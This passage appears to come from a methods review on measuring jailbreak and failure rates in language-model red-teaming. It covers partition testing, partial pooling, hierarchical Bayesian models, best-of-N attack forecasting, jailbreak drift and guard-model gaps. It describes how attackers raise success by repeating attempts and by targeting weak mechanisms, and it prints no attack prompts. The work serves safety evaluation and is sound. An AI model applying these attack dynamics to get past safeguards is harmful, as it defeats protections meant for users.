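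Hamlet and Taylor then varied the number of classes, the tests per class and the failure rates, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. To their surprise, making the inputs within a class behave more alike helped partition testing only a little. It was clearly better only when it ran extra tests where failures were likely. This suggests that a few classes chosen because testers have good reason to expect failures there are more useful than many classes whose inputs behave alike but fail at ordinary rates.

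Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used algebra instead of simulations to show that a poor division can make partition testing many times worse than random testing, but that partition testing is never worse if the classes are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests. Chen and Yu later extended the guarantee to classes of unequal size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size, as in the last column of the table. They also proved that no other allocation guarantees this for every program. *PSALM* (2025) still treats this as an established result for ordinary software testing, and examines whether it holds for a kind of testing with different units and a different pattern of failures.

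The safe approach brings only a modest gain, and in the example the chance of success never rises above 19.0%. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on published programs in which a refined version of proportional testing improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, are more favourable to partition testing and dispute some of the earlier negative conclusions. But *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* points out that classifying inputs takes time. Even an ideal method that takes one input from each error-revealing class becomes less efficient as classification takes longer, and a tester might do better to run more random tests in that time.

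A red team can't simply adopt the guarantee, because proportional testing requires knowing how large each class is, and nobody has a count of all possible role-play prompts. The proofs also assume that classes don't overlap, but many attacks combine mechanisms. I think Hamlet and Taylor's practical advice does carry over. A fine category deserves extra tests when the team has a reason to expect failures there, such as a filter that can't read encoded text.

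### Searching and estimating

Weyuker and Jeng also show that splitting a class of inputs into equal parts, with equal numbers of tests, does not lower the chance of finding a failure. The tester can keep splitting until each part has a single test. This would be a very poor design for estimating failure rates, since one test can only give a rate of 0% or 100%, and the tester would have to merge nearly all the parts under the break-even rule.

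These results are compatible because finding failures requires fewer observations per cell than estimating how common they are. A search succeeds if any cell produces a failure, and spreading tests across cells helps avoid near-duplicates. To report an accurate failure rate for a cell, the team needs repeated observations in that cell.

Hamlet and Taylor draw much the same line between testing to find failures and testing to gain confidence in a program. Someone looking for failures should try strange inputs, but these aren't representative of daily use. In the example above, suppose that all the failing prompts are encoded. Ten tests from each class will then produce one failure in 20 on average, a raw rate of 5%, although only 1% of all prompts fail. Weighting the classes by size corrects this:

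0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%.

The correction requires the true class sizes, however, and in practice the 10% would itself be an estimate from only ten tests.

The arguments for fine categories mostly concern searching for failures. Coverage and detection concern where to look, and repair needs specific failures with a note of what caused them. Severity matters for both searching and estimating, because a team should look harder where a failure would do more harm and give that failure more weight in its estimates. Only Murray and colleagues want detail for estimating, and they rely on expert judgement and outside evidence to fill in the steps.

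These arguments strongly support planning tests and recording results in fine categories, even if the team then combines those categories to calculate rates. Combining categories is quick, but labels that nobody recorded at the time are hard to recover later. I don't see anything in these arguments that justifies reporting a rate based on two or three prompts.

The two tasks overlap, since a team planning its next round of tests wants to know where failures are common. But the team can act on a rough ranking or a single suspicious failure without treating either as a measured rate.

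### Why a network can learn more from finer labels

One machine learning result looks like a direct counterexample to the case for broad categories. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to sort images into two broad groups. Some networks learned from the broad labels alone. Others learned to tell apart eight finer classes, four in each group, and the probabilities of each group's classes were added up to predict the group.

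The networks trained on fine labels were usually better at the broad task when there were few training images, but the networks trained on broad labels overtook them when there were many. The same happened in four image datasets and in a task of predicting forest types from map data. So fine labels helped most when data were scarce, which is when the break-even rule favours pooling.

Fine labels can help because they add a second part to the error that the network minimises during training. The error on the fine label is the error on the broad label plus the error within the broad group. Suppose a network is given an image of a cat and assigns probabilities of 0.50 to cat, 0.40 to dog, 0.06 to car and 0.04 to truck. Its error on the fine label is −ln(0.50) = 0.693. Of this, −ln(0.90) = 0.105 comes from assigning animals a total probability of only 0.90, and −ln(0.50/0.90) = 0.588 comes from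 splitting that total between cat and dog. When images are few, many different solutions fit the broad labels, and the within-group error steers the network towards one that also separates the finer classes. That solution often works better on new images.

Training on fine labels doesn't always help. If the task is to separate animals from vehicles, learning to tell cats from dogs mostly doesn't help, and in one such grouping the networks trained on fine labels never did better. But if the task is to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the network has to learn to tell cats from dogs and trucks from cars anyway, and fine labels gave a consistent advantage. This pattern was less clear in larger networks, and it partly reversed in AlexNet, the largest one tested.

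This is consistent with the break-even rule, which applies to direct estimates, where a failure under role-play does not improve the estimate for encoding. In the network, by contrast, every image adjusts the same internal layer, so a picture of a cat also changes how the network handles dogs and trucks. The finer label adds information to each example without taking examples away from any other class. Pirovano and colleagues scored the networks only on the broad task, so the experiment shows that fine labels can improve a broad prediction, but not how well a few observations can support a fine one. A red team could gain in a similar way only if its estimate for one cell drew on the results in the others.

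## The case for keeping fine categories and sharing data between them

With partial pooling, a team keeps every cell, computes a direct estimate for each, and then moves that estimate part of the way towards the rate estimated from the other cells. This way, the team doesn't have to choose in advance between the noise of narrow categories and the bias of broad ones.

Survey statisticians have shared data between fine categories for decades. A national survey may have a large sample overall but only a handful of respondents in each district, and the branch of statistics that handles such cases is called small area estimation. Its standard model comes from Fay and Herriot, who used it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places.

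### How the weight works

The Fay–Herriot estimate for a cell is

estimate = g × direct estimate + (1 − g) × model prediction,

where

g = t²/(t² + d).

Here d is the sampling variance of the cell's direct estimate, and t² is the between-category variance, now measured around the model prediction. In the simplest version, the prediction for every cell is the average over all cells. If the direct estimate is noisy compared with the real differences between cells, d is large relative to t², g is close to 0, and the cell's final estimate is close to that average. If the direct estimate is precise, g is close to 1.

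When every cell has the same outcome variance s², a cell with m observations has d = s²/m, and the weight simplifies to

g = m/(m + s²/t²).

The ratio s²/t² is the break-even sample size from the case for broad categories. The break-even rule switches from the pooled rate to the direct rate at this size. Partial pooling shifts gradually from one to the other as observations increase, giving each a weight of one half when a cell has s²/t² observations.

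Suppose the average failure rate is 10% and the standard deviation between cells is 5 percentage points, which puts the break-even at 35 prompts per cell. Suppose also that one cell's failure rate stays at 20% as the team adds prompts.

| Failures / prompts in the cell | Direct estimate | g | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 20% | 0.13 | 11.3% |
| 2/10 | 20% | 0.22 | 12.2% |
| 5/25 | 20% | 0.42 | 14.2% |
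| 7/35 | 20% | 0.50 | 15.0% |
| 20/100 | 20% | 0.74 | 17.4% |
| 80/400 | 20% | 0.92 | 19.2% |

One failure in five prompts is weak evidence that the cell is unusual, so its estimate stays close to 10%. After 400 prompts, the other cells have almost no influence on the estimate. Partial pooling can also change which cell looks worst. A cell with one failure in three prompts has a direct estimate of 33%, but its partially pooled estimate is 11.8%, below the 17.4% for the cell with 20 failures in 100. If all cells have the same number of prompts and the same prediction, partial pooling doesn't change their order.

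### Why the average error falls

A weighted estimate can go wrong because the direct estimate is noisy or because the cell differs from the prediction. If these two errors are independent, the mean squared error for a weight g is

g²d + (1 − g)²t².

The weighted estimate's average error is smallest at g = t²/(t² + d), where it equals g × d, or equivalently (1 − g) × t². The direct estimate alone has error d, and the prediction alone has error t². Partial pooling therefore has a lower average error than either one alone, as long as both variances are above zero and the team knows them.

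In practice a team also has to estimate the overall average, which adds a little error. The next table includes this error for the three invented cases from earlier, each with eleven cells of 24 prompts.

| Mean failure rate | Standard deviation between cells | g | Typical error, direct | Typical error, pooled | Typical error, partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 0.41 | 6.0 points | 5.1 points | 4.1 points |
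| 10% | 10 points | 0.75 | 5.8 points | 9.7 points | 5.1 points |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 0.06 | 2.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

The gain from partial pooling is largest when pooling the cells and estimating each one separately work about equally well. The gain nearly vanishes for rare failures, because 24 prompts per cell provide so little information about the differences between cells that the best estimate is almost the pooled one.

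### What the estimate moves towards

For a small cell, the choice of prediction matters more than the exact weight. Suppose privacy prompts fail 12% of the time, encoded prompts 20%, and all prompts 10%. A team has run three encoded prompts about privacy, and one failed. With g = 0.08, moving the direct estimate towards the overall average gives 11.8%. If the team instead adds the privacy and encoding rates and subtracts the overall rate, it predicts 12% + 20% − 10% = 22%, and moving the direct estimate towards that gives 22.9%.

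Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, worked with crossed cells like these. They wanted to estimate how well a model predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital, for each combination of race, age band and gender. Even in a sample of 5,000 patients, eight of the 32 combinations had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

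Their regression has a term for each race, age band and gender, and one for each of the 32 combinations. A penalty pulls these terms towards zero. With no penalty the regression reproduces the direct estimates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same value. They choose a penalty between these extremes by cross-validation, which tests a fitted model on data left out of the fitting. Across 20 samples and six performance measures, this method and two older forms of shrinkage were much more accurate than direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three performed about equally well. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true values about as often as they should.

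### Tests on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) brought the same idea to language-model testing in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. Their empirical Bayes estimator has the same weighted form as Fay–Herriot but estimates t² from the data and then treats it as known. To get t², they take the squared gap between each group's direct estimate and its prediction, subtract the sampling variance, and average over the groups. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

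Their predictions came from a flexible regression on the content of the questions, the model's confidence in its answers, and labels for the model and the task. They tested four small language models on twelve sets of multiple-choice questions, divided by topic or by automatic clustering, and on three text-generation tasks. For each set, they drew a small sample, estimated every group's accuracy, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the whole set. They repeated this 1,000 times.

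On the multiple-choice sets, mean squared error was on average 30% lower than for direct estimates and 20% lower than for the regression alone. The intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones. Their coverage (how often an interval contains the true value) was above 90% on most sets, compared with the intended 95%.

The gain also continued at larger group sizes than a strict break-even rule might suggest. The error was typically 19% below that of direct estimates when every group had ten questions, and still 14% below when every group had 50. The regression alone was 10% better than direct estimates with ten questions per group but 52% worse with 50.

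Empirical Bayes was less accurate than direct estimates in one result, on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, scored by exact match. Its mean squared error was 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for direct estimates. Most BIG-bench groups are large, so the direct estimates were already precise, while the regression was very poor, with an error of 0.0195. The weighting removed nearly all of the regression's error but not enough to match the direct estimates.

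The groups shared fairly crude information. When Fogliato and colleagues removed parts of the regression one at a time, the model labels and confidence scores mattered most, and the content of the questions mattered little. The predictions were therefore close to one average per model. A red team that hopes to learn about one mechanism from a similar one would need a better basis for judging similarity.

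### Adding predictions and a taxonomy

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use two such sources: an easily obtained prediction of each outcome and the tree of categories that contains each cell.

Prediction-powered inference could use an AI judge's verdicts on every response when people can label only a few. Suppose the judge flags 15% of the 1,000 responses in a cell. People label 50 of them, drawn at random, and find violations in 8%, while the judge flagged 10% of the same 50. The judge's rate on the labelled responses is two points too high, so the method lowers its overall figure from 15% to 13%. Adding five points to the human 8% gives the same answer, because the judge flagged 10% of the sample but 15% of the whole cell.

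That correction assumes that the judge is reliable. A tuned version, called the generalized regression estimator in survey statistics, multiplies the five points by a slope estimated from all the cells. With a slope of 0.5, the estimate would be 10.5%. If the judge were useless, the slope would fall towards zero and the estimate would return to the human figure of 8%.

Prediction-powered smoothing uses the tuned estimate instead of the plain direct one in the Fay–Herriot formula. The predictions can then reduce the noise in the direct part, and their average in each cell can improve the model prediction that the estimate moves towards.

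An extension, prediction-powered taxonomy smoothing, adds one random effect for each level of the category tree. For the MLCommons mechanisms, a leaf's predicted rate would be an overall rate plus effects for its family, its category and the leaf itself. The model estimates a separate variance for each level. If families do not differ, their variance falls towards zero and the family heading has little influence. Cells under the same heading therefore share more data only to the extent that the heading predicts their results. This partly answers the objection that a team has to know beforehand which cells belong together.

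Kawano and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets in which every outcome was already known. The first contained answers by phi-4, a Microsoft language model, to 9,324 questions in 34 task types from five benchmarks. They drew 10% of the questions, about 27 per task type, and repeated the draw 100 times. Their predictions were the results of a specialist maths model, the results of a small general model, or each question's historical difficulty, meaning the share of earlier models that answered it correctly. The table gives the typical error in percentage points of accuracy.

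| Method | Maths specialist | Small generalist | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot towards one shared average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Prediction-powered taxonomy smoothing | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

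Taxonomy smoothing was best with every kind of prediction, and the intervals of all these methods contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time. But pooling towards a shared average, without other information, lowered the error by only about 2%. This small gain suggests that g was already close to 1 for most task types, probably because phi-4's accuracy varies a lot between them. The eleven invented hazards with a standard deviation of 5 points have a g of only 0.41, so pooling alone would lower their error by about a third. A red team therefore gains more from plain partial pooling when its cells differ less.

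The two weaker predictors also show that accuracy on single items is a poor guide to what a predictor adds. The specialist and the generalist predicted individual answers about equally well (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33), but the generalist's averages by task type were much more useful. Two AI judges that agree with human labels equally often could likewise differ in how useful their averages are.

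The second dataset, PRISM, holds 68,371 responses from 21 language models, rated for satisfaction from 1 to 100 by the people who received them. Dividing each model's responses into three types of conversation gives 63 categories. A 10% sample has about 108 ratings in each category. Direct estimates were typically off by 2.5 points. The table shows the errors when the estimates also used an AI judge's prediction of each rating, either alone or with facts about the response, such as its length.

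| Method | With the judge | With the judge and facts about the response |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Prediction-powered taxonomy smoothing | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Coverage was again close to 95%, ranging from 94.3% to 96.4%. Kawano and colleagues examined one sample in detail. In the quarter of categories where direct estimates were least precise, intervals averaged 15 points wide for the direct estimates and 7 points for the best smoothed ones.

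Some of this gain may be hard to repeat elsewhere. One of the facts about each response was whether the participant had chosen it over the alternatives, and chosen responses were rated 81.7 on average, compared with 54.1 for the others. Few red teams will have information that tracks the outcome so closely for every attempt. The nearest equivalent may be how often a prompt has broken earlier systems, which resembles the historical difficulty of a question. All these results depend on random sampling, and when Kawano and colleagues made rejected responses more likely to enter the sample, the resulting bias did not shrink as the sample grew.

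### Choosing how much to smooth

The taxonomy lowered the error on PRISM when the team had only the judge, but raised it once the other facts were available. No method was best in every case, so a team needs a way to choose one using its own sample.

Teams usually compare candidate methods by cross-validation. They randomly divide the labelled items in each category into, say, five parts, fit each method on four of them, and compare its estimates with the direct estimates from the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out. The average squared gap between the two sets of estimates is a naive score for the method.

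This score is far too pessimistic because the held-out direct estimate is itself noisy, so even a method with perfect estimates would appear to have errors. The score also favours methods that stay close to the direct estimate, including its errors, because all five parts come from one sample. If that sample happens to contain too many easy items, each part will tend to contain too many.

Kawano and colleagues correct for both. An earlier adjustment removes the effect of splitting the sample, and they then compute

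corrected score = adjusted score − d + 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is between the direct estimate and the candidate's estimate. For the direct estimate itself, the covariance is d, so its score rises by d. A candidate that used no labels would have a covariance of zero, and its score would fall by d.

In 100 samples from PRISM, choosing methods by the corrected score gave a typical error of 1.54 points. Choosing by the naive score worked just as well (1.53), as did fitting the methods on half of the data and checking them on the other half (1.56). But the corrected score gave a more accurate estimate of the error, at 1.07 times the true error on average. The naive score overstated the error by a factor of four, and the even split by a factor of 2.6. Developers need an accurate error estimate to decide whether a set of estimates is good enough to use.

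Individual samples can differ from the average, though. In the one sample that the paper works through, the corrected score ranked all seven candidates correctly but estimated the winner's error at 1.09, when its true error over repeated samples was 1.53. Kawano and colleagues also tested the score only on fairly large samples, with an average of about 108 or 217 ratings per category. Splitting a cell of six prompts into five parts would leave about one prompt in each, and the PRISM results don't show that the score would work with so few.

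### Few categories and very small cells

The formula for g needs a value for t², which the team must estimate from only eleven observed rates, one per hazard. Suppose again that the true standard deviation is 5 points and each hazard has 24 prompts. If the observed rates roughly follow a bell curve, then in about 18% of tests they will vary no more than expected from sampling noise alone. The team will then estimate t² as zero and give all eleven hazards the same rate. In the middle 95% of tests, the estimated g will range from 0 to about 0.71, although the best value is 0.41.

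A poor estimate of t² wastes much of the gain from pooling, but it doesn't usually make the result worse than no pooling at all. A team that always used a weight at one end of that range would have a typical error of 5.1 or 4.7 points, compared with 6.0 for direct estimates. Reading an estimate of zero as proof that the hazards are alike is a more serious mistake. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in one kind of error across their 32 patient groups, and concluded that the samples were too small to tell.

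Estimates are less reliable with very few categories. In two tests on tabular data with fewer than ten groups, Fogliato and colleagues found that their regression alone beat the weighted estimate, though both beat direct estimates. A fully Bayesian model starts from a range of plausible values for t² and averages over those that fit the data, which avoids relying on one bad estimate. But with only four attack families, the answer will depend heavily on the starting range.

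Very small cells cause a different problem. Fay–Herriot treats a direct estimate as the truth plus bell-shaped noise, and this approximation is worst when a cell has only a few yes-or-no results. If no prompt in the cell succeeds, the usual formula for the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, gives d = 0. Then g equals 1, so the observed 0% is treated as exact and the cell borrows nothing from the others, even though it has the least information.

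Kawano and colleagues left task types out of the comparison whenever all the sampled answers agreed. This excluded an average of 0.6 of the 34 task types per 10% sample, so it hardly affected their results. It would be common in red-teaming, because if the true failure rate is 10%, more than half of all cells with six prompts will show no failures. Herlihy and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating one variance for all groups and dividing it by each group's size. This is reasonable when failure rates are similar, but it overstates the noise in cells with much lower rates.

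Related prompts have the opposite effect on the weight. If 24 attack prompts are rewrites of six requests, a team that treats the prompts as independent will set d too low and g too high, so it will pool less than it should.

### The unusual cell

The most serious objection to partial pooling in red-teaming is that it can understate how bad a cell is when that cell really is much worse than the others. Partial pooling lowers the average error over all cells by pulling extreme results toward the average, on the assumption that they are partly luck. It does this even when a cell's extreme result reflects a real danger.

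In the earlier example of eleven hazards with 24 prompts each, ten have a true failure rate of 10% and one has a rate of 20%. The best weight to put on each hazard's own observed rate, for the set as a whole, is 0.18. The partially pooled estimate for the worst hazard then averages 12.6%. Its typical error is 7.8 points, slightly better than the 8.2 for a direct estimate. But it is nearly always too low, while a direct estimate is too high about as often as it is too low.

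The difference matters if the team acts on a threshold, such as investigating every hazard with an estimated rate above 15%. With direct estimates, it will catch the bad hazard in about 74% of tests, but with partially pooled estimates it will do so in only about one in six. Direct estimates also lead to more false alarms, about two of the ten ordinary hazards in each test, compared with about one every three tests with partial pooling. A team that would much rather investigate an ordinary hazard than miss a bad one should not keep the same threshold when it switches to partially pooled estimates.

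The intervals that Fogliato and colleagues use have a similar limitation. Their 95% coverage is guaranteed only on average over all groups, so they could meet that standard while repeatedly missing the same unusual group. Fogliato and colleagues also caution that someone who cares about only some of the groups shouldn't choose a method by its average error over all of them. Release decisions often depend on one or two severe hazards, so this caution applies to them.

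The team has three partial remedies. If it knows why a cell might be different, such as an encoding that a filter can't read, it can include that fact in the model prediction, and the cell's estimate will move towards those of other cells that share the feature. It can leave a severe hazard out of the pool and run more prompts on it. It can also publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, so readers see both the 20% and the 12.6%. None of these remedies helps with a dangerous cell that nobody had reason to suspect and that has only a few observations, since the direct estimate for that cell is unreliable too.

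### Use in safety testing

The studies by Fogliato and by Kawano and their colleagues measure accuracy and satisfaction, not attack success. The part of Fogliato and colleagues' study closest to safety is a set of questions about hate speech, which test whether a model answers correctly, not whether an attacker can make it produce hate speech. Attack success rates are often close to zero, and a few cells may account for most of the failures, so a method that works well for accuracies spread around the middle of the scale may work less well for attack success rates.

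Hierarchical models, also known as multilevel models, fit such data better. They estimate all the levels of a dataset together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, presents a framework and software for these models. In a typical evaluation, repeated attempts belong to a question, questions to a subject and subjects to a wider domain. Red-team data could be organised in the same way, with repeated attempts grouped by request, requests by mechanism and mechanisms by family.

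For yes-or-no results, the framework models the count of successes directly and doesn't need the bell curve. It expresses each success rate p through its log-odds,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + effects of the groups to which the attempt belongs.

Zero failures in six prompts then count as six observations, not as proof that the failure rate is zero. The log-odds scale also suits rare failures. A mechanism that doubles the odds of failure raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 20% rate to about 33%. An effect fixed in percentage points could be trivial for one hazard and very large for another.

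Luettgau and colleagues say that such models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation, whereas the rule of thumb for conventional tests is 20 to 30 per group. They also argue against comparing a single estimate with a safety threshold. If the threshold is 25%, results of 24.9% and 25.1% shouldn't lead to opposite decisions, and a Bayesian model can give the probability that the true rate exceeds the threshold. That would also help with the unusual cell, since a team could investigate any hazard with, say, a one-in-five chance of exceeding its threshold.

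Sharing data between categories takes more work and involves more choices. Someone has to specify the model, choose starting assumptions for its parameters, and check that the software has found a stable solution. Estimates for categories with few observations are stable because they also use data from other categories, so an estimate can be stable but wrong if its category doesn't resemble those others.

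*HiBayES* and its successors mostly concern capabilities. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods on question answering and on a benchmark of multi-step agentic tasks. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimate of how much reasoning helped moved only a quarter as much as the estimate from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. According to the paper, hierarchical models are still rarely used in AI evaluation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to check whether stopping a test early changes its conclusions. Arawjo sees advantages in Bayesian methods for small samples but leaves them for a future version of the software.

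Researchers have begun to analyse attack data in a similar way. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) fits a Bayesian mixed-effects model to jailbreak results, but it compares techniques and harm categories with a reference category rather than pulling them towards a common average.

Red teams could test partial pooling on their own data, as Fogliato and colleagues did. They would need a dataset large enough to treat its full results as the true rates, such as the roughly 12,000 candidate prompts that MLCommons ran on twelve systems. A team could draw a few prompts per cell, compare the direct, pooled and partially pooled estimates with the rates from the full dataset, and report the error for the worst cells separately from the average. The comparison would apply only to the prompts in the dataset, not to others an attacker might write.

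## The case that an attacker invalidates category averages

Direct, pooled and partially pooled estimates all describe prompts that somebody has already tried. People who distrust all category averages argue that the next attempt may be quite different because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Attackers can break the stable-environment assumption by targeting the weakest cell, repeating an attempt until it works, or using an attack that was unknown when the red team ran its tests.

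### Going for the weakest cell

Suppose a category contains ten mechanisms, and a red team has tried them equally often. Nine succeed 2% of the time and the tenth succeeds 40% of the time. The category average is

(9 × 2% + 40%)/10 = 5.8%,

but an attacker who knows which mechanism is weak will succeed 40% of the time. That attacker faces the maximum of the ten rates, which is nearly seven times the mean.

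An attacker can also start without knowing which mechanism is weak. An attacker who picks mechanisms at random will need about 17 tries, on average, to get a first success, and there is a 69% chance that this success came from the weak mechanism. By reusing the mechanism that worked, the attacker can then expect to succeed 28% of the time. In general, adaptive testing finds more failures than fixed tests do.

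The maximum rate depends on how finely a team divides the attempts. Suppose the cells' true rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest rate will average about 18% among eleven cells and about 24% among 187. If each prompt is its own cell, a single prompt that works every time makes the maximum 100%. So a team that uses worst-case rates instead of averages still has to decide how large its categories should be.

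The worst cell also has to be found, and the highest observed rate is a poor guide when cells are small. If ten cells each have a true failure rate of 10% and are tested ten times, the highest observed rate will be about 26% on average. With 100 trials per cell, it will still average about 15%.

This selection bias nearly disappears when one cell is much worse than the others. With ten trials for each of the mechanisms in the first example, the highest observed rate averages 40.1%, almost exactly the true maximum. But a team can't tell from the highest observed rate which situation it is in. That rate is exactly 30% in about 40% of tests when all ten cells are alike, and in about 22% when one has a true rate of 40%.

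The usual remedy is to choose the cell with one set of prompts and estimate its rate with another. If all ten cells are alike, the second set will give a 10% rate on average. This estimate applies only to the chosen cell, though, and if the team chose the wrong one, the highest true rate among the cells is above that cell's rate. Partial pooling reduces the bias without new prompts, but it also lowers the estimate for a cell whose failure rate really is high.

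### Repeating an attempt

Two categories can have the same failure rate on a single try and differ enormously after many. In one category, every prompt succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who tries a prompt 100 times will get at least one success with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

In the other category, 1% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. After 100 tries per prompt, the success rate is still 1%.

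The team has to run each prompt several times to distinguish these categories, because a single yes-or-no result doesn't show whether the same prompt would give the same answer again. Grouping the results differently can't make up for the missing runs.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn such repeated results into a forecast. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution across requests. This is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are α and β, its mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean a smaller α implies larger differences between requests. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries is

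1 − Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, this is close to

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The next table applies the first formula to three distributions with a mean of 1%, and adds the two extreme categories.

| How success is spread over requests | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
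| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| α = 1, β = 99 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| α = 0.01, β = 0.99 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 1% always succeed, the rest never | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The main attraction of fine categories is that the requests in them are alike, but for a given single-try success rate, the more alike the requests are, the faster repetition raises the success rate. If a category's low average comes from a few requests that always work, repeating the others gains the attacker nothing.

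To fit α and β, Feng and colleagues count the successes for each request in a small number of tries. Their method treats no successes in 100 tries as evidence of a low chance, not as proof of a zero one. They then start from the observed success rate at n tries and extrapolate:

success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 tries and α is 0.4, for example, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%.

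They tested the forecasts on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attackers, two target models and two AI judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over the twelve combinations. A simpler method, which assumes that each request will keep its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it assumes that requests that haven't succeeded yet never will. The beta forecast's largest miss was in a combination where the true rate was 88.6%. It predicted 82.5%, while the simpler method predicted 67.0%.

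The forecasts' average error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Each hazard in the MLCommons benchmark has only 24 seed prompts, so a separate forecast for one hazard would have less data than Feng and colleagues tried. They also warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attacker, target and judge, and may change if any of these changes.

Repeated tries can also reverse a ranking. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attacker had a lower success rate than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 tries, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other, according to one judge. A developer who relied on single-try rates would therefore focus on the wrong attack if real attackers can make a few dozen tries.

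A weakness of the forecast is that it assumes a fixed α. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in tries cuts it by the same factor. Biroli (2026) tested this on open models in *Escaping Alignment*, using 400 harmful prompts and up to 10,000 tries per prompt. He found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, so the last remaining prompts succeeded sooner than a power law predicts. The errors that Feng and colleagues report are mostly in the same direction, with nine of their twelve forecasts too low and two too high.

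Biroli replaces the beta distribution with one that contains fewer extremely resistant prompts. With fits based on at most 100 tries, his forecasts of the share of prompts still resisting after more tries were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The beta forecasts were off by factors of 1.7 and 2.0 on the two models he compared. On the first model, the methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries and differed only when fewer than one prompt in 1,000 was still resisting. At that point, the forecast error changes the attack success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which would matter to a developer who relies on a handful of requests staying safe but hardly to anyone who reports an overall rate.

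With both methods, once almost every prompt in a set has succeeded, the hardest one determines the rest of the curve, and a different set would have a different hardest prompt. Biroli says that even 400 prompts are few enough to limit most of his fits.

His check on the judges is more worrying for anyone who plans to count successes over many tries. People who read a sample of responses without seeing the verdicts agreed with only 14% of the violations one AI judge flagged on one model, and with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Each additional try gives a judge another chance to flag a safe response by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, then after 100 tries per prompt it will record at least one successful attack on about 63% of prompts, even for a system that never fails.

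Real prompts seem to be a mixture of the two extremes. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) finds that, across ten responses to the same prompt, judge scores were identical for most prompts but ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest for nearly one in five. For those prompts, a single try is nearly useless as a measure of the worst that can happen.

### Attacks that appear later

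Attackers also change their methods over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month and tested it on later months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

Those figures can support either side. The detector still caught more than 94% of the attacks in use nine months later, so the newer jailbreaks must have had much in common with the older ones. But a team that reported the original 0.2% as its miss rate would have understated it by a factor of 27.

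The drift was slow enough for retraining to keep up. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% without retraining. They used a stricter limit on false alarms for this comparison. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it, and they simulated part of the data from users' votes on a website that listed jailbreaks. Their results therefore describe how popular jailbreaking methods changed in 2023, and an attacker trying to evade the detector could change methods faster.

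A sudden change can do much more damage. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tests LlamaGuard-8B, a model that screens prompts for other models, on 100 plain harmful prompts and 300 jailbreak prompts of three kinds missing from its training. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of the plain prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three kinds of jailbreak. Nobody could have worked out those three rates from the 72%, and their average of 27% is a poor estimate of the 50% and the 12%.

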